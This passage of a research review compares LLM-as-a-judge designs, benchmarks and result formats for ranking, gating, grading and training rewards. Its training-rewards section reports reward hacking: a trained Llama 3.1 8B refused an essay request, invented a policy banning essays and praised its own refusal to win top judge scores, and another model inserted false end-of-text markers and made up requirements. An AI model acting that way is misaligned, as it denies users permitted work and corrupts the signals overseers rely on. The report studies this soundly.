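Each judge did best on the kind of test it had trained for, where it came close to GPT-4 or beat it. On other kinds of test, the results fell sharply. Prometheus was below chance when it had to compare two answers in one input, but much of this was due to the format. When it scored the answers separately and a program compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. With this method, it also beat both JudgeLM and PandaLM on Auto-J's test, although they had trained on comparisons. A judge was not always the most accurate on its own test, since Auto-J was more accurate than PandaLM on PandaLM's test.

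The team also used LLMBar, where guessing gives 50%. On its four sets of misleading pairs, the fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, which means they chose the worse answer more than half the time. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. GPT-4 again led the fine-tuned judges on tests of a single quality. It recognised invented answers to questions with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for Auto-J and 47.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus, even though the researchers used the pass mark that worked best for each of those two judges.

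Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions, because replacing the prompt for a specific quality with the original, general one made little difference in most of their results. On the safety test, however, Auto-J's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 71.8% with the general prompt. They also find that JudgeLM and PandaLM ignored a request to reason before the verdict. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. It also cut GPT-4's accuracy on that test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this weakness isn't confined to fine-tuned judges.

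Their explanation is that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data: Vicuna writing its verdict as text, Vicuna with a small classification layer instead, and DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, so the ability to write text added almost nothing. The three also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4, but this is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same labels are likely to agree. An earlier version of the paper, by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), reports that DeBERTa did better than all four judges on every misleading set in LLMBar, but still scored below 50% on three of the four sets.

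Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge can't generally replace GPT-4, and that users should check how far their task overlaps with the judge's training. The evidence supports this for the four judges tested. It doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because they compared small fine-tuned models from 2023 with a much larger model, not with the same small models before judge training.

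### Later judges on shared benchmarks

*S2J* (2025), a paper on linking a model's problem-solving and judging abilities, includes that missing comparison. The table combines *S2J*'s results for RewardBench and RMB, another preference test, with results from *CompassJudger-2* (2025) for JudgerBenchV2. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

| Model | RewardBench | RMB | JudgerBenchV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
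| Qwen2.5, no judge training | 79.1 | 71.4 | – |
| RISE-Judge, trained from Qwen2.5 | 88.2 | 74.7 | 46.1 |
| CompassJudger-2 | 84.9 | 76.5 | 60.5 |
| RRM | 82.2 | 67.9 | – |

RISE-Judge improved on Qwen2.5 on both tests, so judge training doesn't have to make a model worse outside its own test set. On RewardBench, training raised the score from 58.3 to 76.5 on the difficult chat cases but lowered it from 97.5 to 92.2 on the easy ones. The order of the judges also changes with the benchmark. RISE-Judge is ahead of CompassJudger-2 on RewardBench, behind it on RMB and 14 points behind it on JudgerBenchV2. The final JudgerBenchV2 score works out as the average of accuracy and a second measure based on differences from the expected results. On accuracy alone, the gap is 8 points.

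*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison with large prompted models. It contains 1,865 requests, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most requests, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four. A separate "ties" section has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a judge earns credit for scoring all the correct answers above all the wrong ones without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The table shows the fine-tuned judge LMUnit, two prompted models and the best scalar reward model.

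| Model | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), scalar | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

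LMUnit beat both prompted models on average, though Gemini scored 17 points higher in mathematics. The average gives each section the same weight, even though the mathematics and instruction sections are small. Weighting every request equally would widen LMUnit's lead over Gemini from 2.6 points to about 6. Malik and colleagues also tried two prompts for each generative model, one that shows all four answers and one that asks for separate ratings, and reported the better result, so figures in the same column can come from different formats.

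These results refute the strongest reading of Huang and colleagues' conclusion, that a fine-tuned judge can compete only on tasks like those it was trained on. They don't settle how fine-tuned judges compare with the best models of late 2026, because the prompted models in the table date from the first half of 2025. The newer comparisons described earlier show that specialised judges can still win, but the margin depends on the task. The small judges trained by Zangooei and colleagues beat Gemini 3.6 Flash on average, while Decider won some comparisons with recent prompted judges and lost others.

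Papers that use the same benchmark may not run the same test. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. JudgePanel uses 620 pairs and RTLC only the 350 written by GPT-4o, while *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses a smaller subset and limits the length of the judge's output. That report also warns that its comparison scores on RM-Bench can't be set directly against those of scalar reward models, which score each answer alone. Prompted baselines can vary too, since RTLC raised the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on JudgeBench by changing only the prompting.

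Old test sets are also still in use. Yang and colleagues built FairJudge in 2026 and tested it on the PandaLM and JudgeLM sets, whose answers come from models such as LLaMA and Vicuna.

### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

The age of the answers a judge is trained on matters. Singh and colleagues tested how judges trained on older models' answers evaluate those of newer models. They used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions, and divided the models that answered them into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so that the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models.

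The researchers trained judges from three base models, using critiques written by GPT-4o. The table shows consistent accuracy for the judges trained with a combination of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This measure counts a judge as correct only if it gives the right verdict with the answers in both orders. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| Base model | Test answers | Before training | Trained on older answers | Trained on newer answers |
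|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older | 30.8% | 58.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Older | 33.8% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Ministral 8B | Newer | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | Older | 40.8% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 24B | Newer | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All three judges trained on older answers did 3 to 6 points worse on newer ones. Singh and colleagues treat this drop as a failure to generalise. But the untrained models also lost 3 to 5 points on the newer answers, so part of the drop may be because these come from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Training on newer answers added 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 points. These gains are better evidence that judges become outdated, because they come from comparing two judges on the same cases. Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B in their text and conclude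 that larger judges benefit more, but their full results show that gain for Ministral 8B.

Judges trained on newer answers performed fairly well on older ones, with results between 2.9 points lower and 2.1 points higher than those of judges trained on older answers. A developer who replaces an old judge with a retrained one therefore loses little performance on older answers.

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried training the older judge for one more round on newer answers, using only DPO. This nearly closed the accuracy gap between older and newer answers for Ministral and Mistral. But Ministral's gap closed because its accuracy on older answers fell, while its accuracy on newer answers barely changed (54.9% before and 54.8% after). For all three base models, judges trained on newer answers from the start were still about 4 points more accurate on those answers.

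Unfamiliar questions often reduce a judge's accuracy more than unfamiliar answers do. Among the judges trained on newer answers, Mistral was 81.3% accurate on new answers to questions from its training data, but 71.1% accurate on unseen questions. The gap was 6.4 points for Ministral and 5.9 for Llama. Mistral was equally accurate on both sets of questions before training, so the difference came from training rather than from easier questions. Mistral had probably learned some of the solutions.

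The effects were generally smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning. The study covers only comparisons with a checkable answer, so the figures may not apply to scores for style or helpfulness. They do show that a judge's published accuracy can go out of date. A team that reuses training questions in its test, or tests on answers from the same models that supplied its training answers, can report an accuracy several points higher than a team that avoids both.

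### What a fair comparison holds constant

In a fair comparison, every judge evaluates the same answers to the same questions against the same labels, and none has trained on those questions or on labels from the same source. Either all the judges get reference answers or none do, because a reference answer can make the task easier.

The input template is an exception, since forcing one template on every judge penalises those trained on another. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of preferences between legal answers, sensibly runs fine-tuned judges with their own templates, gives all general-purpose models one standard prompt, and lets scalar reward models score answers without a prompt. It measures all three types by accuracy on the same pairs. For models that read both answers together, it averages the results over both answer orders.

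Even on a common measure, judges' results are comparable only if ties are counted the same way. The item-level data in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* record ties as fractions of a point. These make up only about 2% of the results, so the rule for ties has little effect there, but it greatly affects the results of a judge that ties on 60% of pairs. Converting scores into winners can also change the result, because the same judge may prefer a different answer when it compares the two directly.

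Researchers also need to test the base model before judge training, as *S2J* does, to find out what fine-tuning contributed. Other teams can recalculate the result under their own rules if researchers publish the number of right, wrong, tied and unreadable verdicts for each order of the answers, instead of a single percentage.

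## Which design suits which job

The right judge depends on how its verdicts will be used. Verdicts good enough to rank 20 systems may be useless for deciding whether a single answer is safe to send.

### Ranking systems

A ranking needs only relative quality, so both scores and comparisons can produce one. With 20 systems and 500 prompts, the number of judge calls is:

- **Scoring every answer:** 20 × 500 = 10,000
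- **Comparing 19 systems with the twentieth, in both orders:** 19 × 500 × 2 = 19,000
- **Comparing all 190 pairs, in both orders:** 190 × 500 × 2 = 190,000

Judging takes much longer when the model also writes critiques. Zhu and colleagues timed the smallest JudgeLM on about 5,000 pairs with one GPU. Giving scores alone took 24 minutes, while giving scores with reasons took 6 hours 40 minutes, almost 17 times as long. The table applies those rates to the three designs.

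| Design | Calls | Verdicts only | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 10,000 | 48 minutes | 13 hours |
| Fixed baseline | 19,000 | 1.5 hours | 25 hours |
| All pairs | 190,000 | 15 hours | 10.6 days |

The scoring times are probably a little high, because each input would contain one answer instead of two. Unlike JudgeLM, a judge that writes its critique before its scores always takes the longer time.

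Scoring is cheapest, but Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that its reliability has a limit that more prompts can't raise. Each judge favours certain systems in ways that other judges don't share. If σₛ² is the variance between systems that the judges agree on, and σₛⱼ² is the variance from these individual preferences, the reliability of one judge's results approaches

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

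as the number of prompts grows. With six current models as judges and a general 0–5 rubric, the limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench prompts and between 0.83 and 0.93 on three other sets. Comparison with a fixed baseline had a limit of 0.99, though this estimate rests on only 11 systems and four judges. Anand contrasts it with scoring limits of 0.60 to 0.80, most of which come from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge. Against current judges, comparison's advantage is smaller.

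Better instructions also help scoring. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the limit for a panel of eight judges rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 at 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3. All three changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

Each comparison needs to be run with the answers in both orders, because a system in Anand's test won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Even then, a test with 500 prompts and one judge can reliably detect only differences in win rate of about 10 points or more. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points, so a developer ranking 20 systems should expect many neighbours in the ranking to be too close to separate.

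The choice of baseline matters too. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 systems in turn as the baseline on 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from a mid-ranked baseline, Gemma 3 27B, had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs. With the strongest system, o3, as the baseline, the correlation was 0.818. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other system, so those verdicts didn't show how the other systems compared with each other. A trial on ten prompts was enough to identify the least useful baselines.

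Comparing all pairs improves the ranking surprisingly little for the number of extra comparisons it needs. In the same study, its ranking had a correlation of 0.495, compared with an average of 0.480 for a single baseline, with people's ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a larger gain with 20 systems, from 0.821 to 0.863. They also propose a schedule that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new system with opponents near its likely rank. Adding a twentieth system then takes about five opponents instead of 19, or 5,000 calls instead of 19,000.

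A sensible default for ranking systems is to have the judge compare each one with a mid-ranked baseline, showing the two answers in both orders, and to compare systems directly only when they finish close together. The judge should apply the same criteria to every system, and those criteria should address style, because an assertive tone sways comparisons more than scores. Error totals can also rank systems, but they penalise long answers, and listing the errors takes the judge as long as writing critiques.

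### Accepting or rejecting single outputs

When an agent is about to call a tool, the judge must allow or block a single output. This requires a yes-or-no verdict, or a score with a pass mark, on a criterion stated in advance. A comparison doesn't help, because it produces a winner even when both replies are harmful. The judge could instead list errors and reject any output with a serious one, but it would then block good outputs whenever it invented a serious error. Usually no reference answer exists, because the request is new.

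The main difficulty is deciding what counts as meeting a criterion. Zangooei and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model applies a standard learned in training, which rarely matches the developer's. Their results for "AI-ness", one of their six criteria, fit this explanation. GPT 5.6 had a macro-F1 of 35.9 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 53.9, while their small judge, trained on labelled examples of the criterion, reached 74.2.

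A pass mark also fails if the scores hardly vary. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many models gave every reply the same score, so any pass mark would have accepted all the replies or none. Score inflation causes a milder form of the problem. The pass mark therefore has to be set using labelled examples of the actual task, and a judge whose scores don't separate good examples from bad ones is unsuitable whatever its benchmark results. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, ranked judges once by their comparisons and once by their scores. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.809, so a judge that compares well doesn't always score well.

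Small error rates add up when a judge checks every step. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good steps and its mistakes are independent, only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of flawless 20-step runs will finish without an interruption.

A judge may score an answer more accurately if it also sees a second one. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, judges with detailed rubrics assigned more accurate scores when they read two responses side by side. A developer could try this in production by showing the judge a stored borderline answer next to each new one, though *MENLO* did not test that setup.

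### Diagnosing faults

An error list best suits an editor or developer who wants to fix an answer, because it shows what is wrong and where in a form that a program can count. Scores and comparisons show neither, and a free-text critique may show both, but someone has to read it. The criteria should define the error types so that the same fault gets the same label each time. The judge should also have a reference answer for questions with one right answer, and the source text for summaries.

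A shorter format may be enough for conversations. With the scoring prompt in *RankJudge*, the judge reports a score, whether the conversation is flawed, the worst round and one of seven types of flaw. This format records the main flaw but omits any others.

Diagnosis requires written critiques, so it is slow to run on every answer. At JudgeLM's rates, critiquing 10,000 answers would take about 13 hours. Scoring them all first and critiquing only the lowest 500 would take 88 minutes, with 48 for the scores and 40 for the critiques, but faulty answers with inflated scores would never be critiqued. Judges also report some errors that don't exist and miss others, so a person should check the listed errors before acting on them.

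### Grading against a known answer

A judge that marks exams needs to give scores, using a marking scheme and a reference answer. Comparing two answers only shows which is better, and without the reference the judge has to solve the problem itself. If only the final answer counts, checking it against the reference is often enough. Giving partial credit is much harder, even when the judge has both the marking scheme and the reference answer.

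*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 224 real high-school exam solutions, 16 for each of 14 problems. The researchers transcribed the handwriting, translated it into English and removed cases where transcription errors could affect the mark. Four prompted judges received the problem, a reference solution with a step-by-step marking scheme, and the student's work. The researchers also had language models write 224 solutions as if they were students, and human experts marked these solutions in the same way.

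| Judge | Exact mark, students | Exact mark, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker gave the same mark as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student solutions, and their marks never differed by two points. The marking scheme was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently.

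Gemini made 64 serious errors when grading student work. In 26 of them, it misjudged the severity of a student's mistake, often by giving partial credit for work after a calculation error when the marking scheme gave none. Another 20 involved gaps in the student's logic, which Gemini tended not to penalize. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual notation.

Several remedies failed. Gemini's rate of serious errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8% when it was told to verify its work first. Given two marked examples from the same problem, Gemini and Qwen still gave the exact mark less than 40% of the time. Rewriting 72 badly marked solutions in a standard style left 89% of them badly marked, and some of the other 11% might have improved on a second run without the rewriting.

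Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to students' reasoning, which is harder for a language model to predict than machine-written errors. A different mix of marks in the two sets could also contribute, because a fully correct solution is easier to mark than a half-finished one. Either way, a judge's accuracy on machine-written solutions can't be taken as its accuracy on students' work. None of the four judges was fine-tuned, so an obvious next step is to train one on real marked work and test it. Until a judge passes such a test, a teacher should review any mark that matters.

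### Supplying rewards for training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request and learns from the ones that the judge rates highest. Only differences between answers to the same request count, and judges can be poor at detecting them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 among answers to the same request. Picking the answer it scored highest out of four achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. On a separate set of pairs, comparing the answers directly raised this share from 21% to 61%. These results favour direct comparison over separate scoring, although the study tested selection and not training.

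In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges by using them to train other models. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, used those judges to supply the rewards for three other small models, and then evaluated the results with gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others reasoned first, after learning to imitate the large model's reasoning.

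The table shows how closely the fine-tuned judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b, and how gpt-oss-120b rated the models trained with those judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Result format | Match with gpt-oss-120b | Its ratings of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scoring | 87.8 agreement | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scoring | 89.7 agreement | Fell |
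| 4B, reasoning | Scoring | 85.9 agreement | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning | Scoring | 89.3 agreement | Rose |
| 8B, no reasoning | Comparison | 90.0% accuracy | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | Comparison | 94.8% accuracy | Rose |

A judge's agreement with the standard on a fixed test did not predict how well it worked for training other models. Among the scoring judges, the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed most closely with the standard, yet models trained with it received almost perfect rewards from it while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. A larger judge delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Reasoning alone did not prevent it either, since judges that had learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b failed in the same way.

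The trained Llama 3.1 8B got high scores by fooling its judge. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, invented a policy that banned essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave this the top score. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected, and explicit rules against it in the judge's prompt didn't stop it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

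The model trained with the reasoning comparison judge still learned to game it, by inserting false end-of-text markers and making up extra requirements that its own answer met. Training also took about six times as long as with a judge that scores each answer separately, because eight answers need eight scores but 28 pairwise comparisons.

A model trained against a judge generally learns whatever gets a good verdict, which can include tricks that make its answers worse. A second language model may reward the same tricks, so people or programs outside the training loop have to check the results. A good time to read the outputs is when the reward suddenly jumps, since ratings in this study rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

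Scores are the practical choice for training rewards because they take less compute, preferably as an average weighted by the probability the judge gives each possible score, so that fewer answers tie. Reference answers can help where a stronger model can write them. Using an error total as the reward looks risky, because the model being trained could avoid penalties by writing less.

### Designs matched to jobs

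In the table, E marks a choice that rests mainly on experiments and R one that rests mainly on reasoning.

| Job | Result format | Criteria | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Comparison with a mid-ranked baseline, in both orders (E) | The same for every system (R) | For tasks with one right answer (E) |
| Accepting or rejecting outputs | Yes or no, or a score with a tested pass mark (R) | One explicit criterion, learned from labelled cases (E) | Usually unavailable (R) |
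| Diagnosing faults | Error list (R) | Defined error types (R) | For single-answer questions; source text for summaries (E) |
| Grading against a known answer | Score, with human review of partial credit (E) | Step-by-step marking scheme (R) | Always (E) |
| Supplying training rewards | Averaged score (E), with outside checks on the trained model (R) | Explicit, but no protection against tricks (E) | Where a stronger model can write one (E) |
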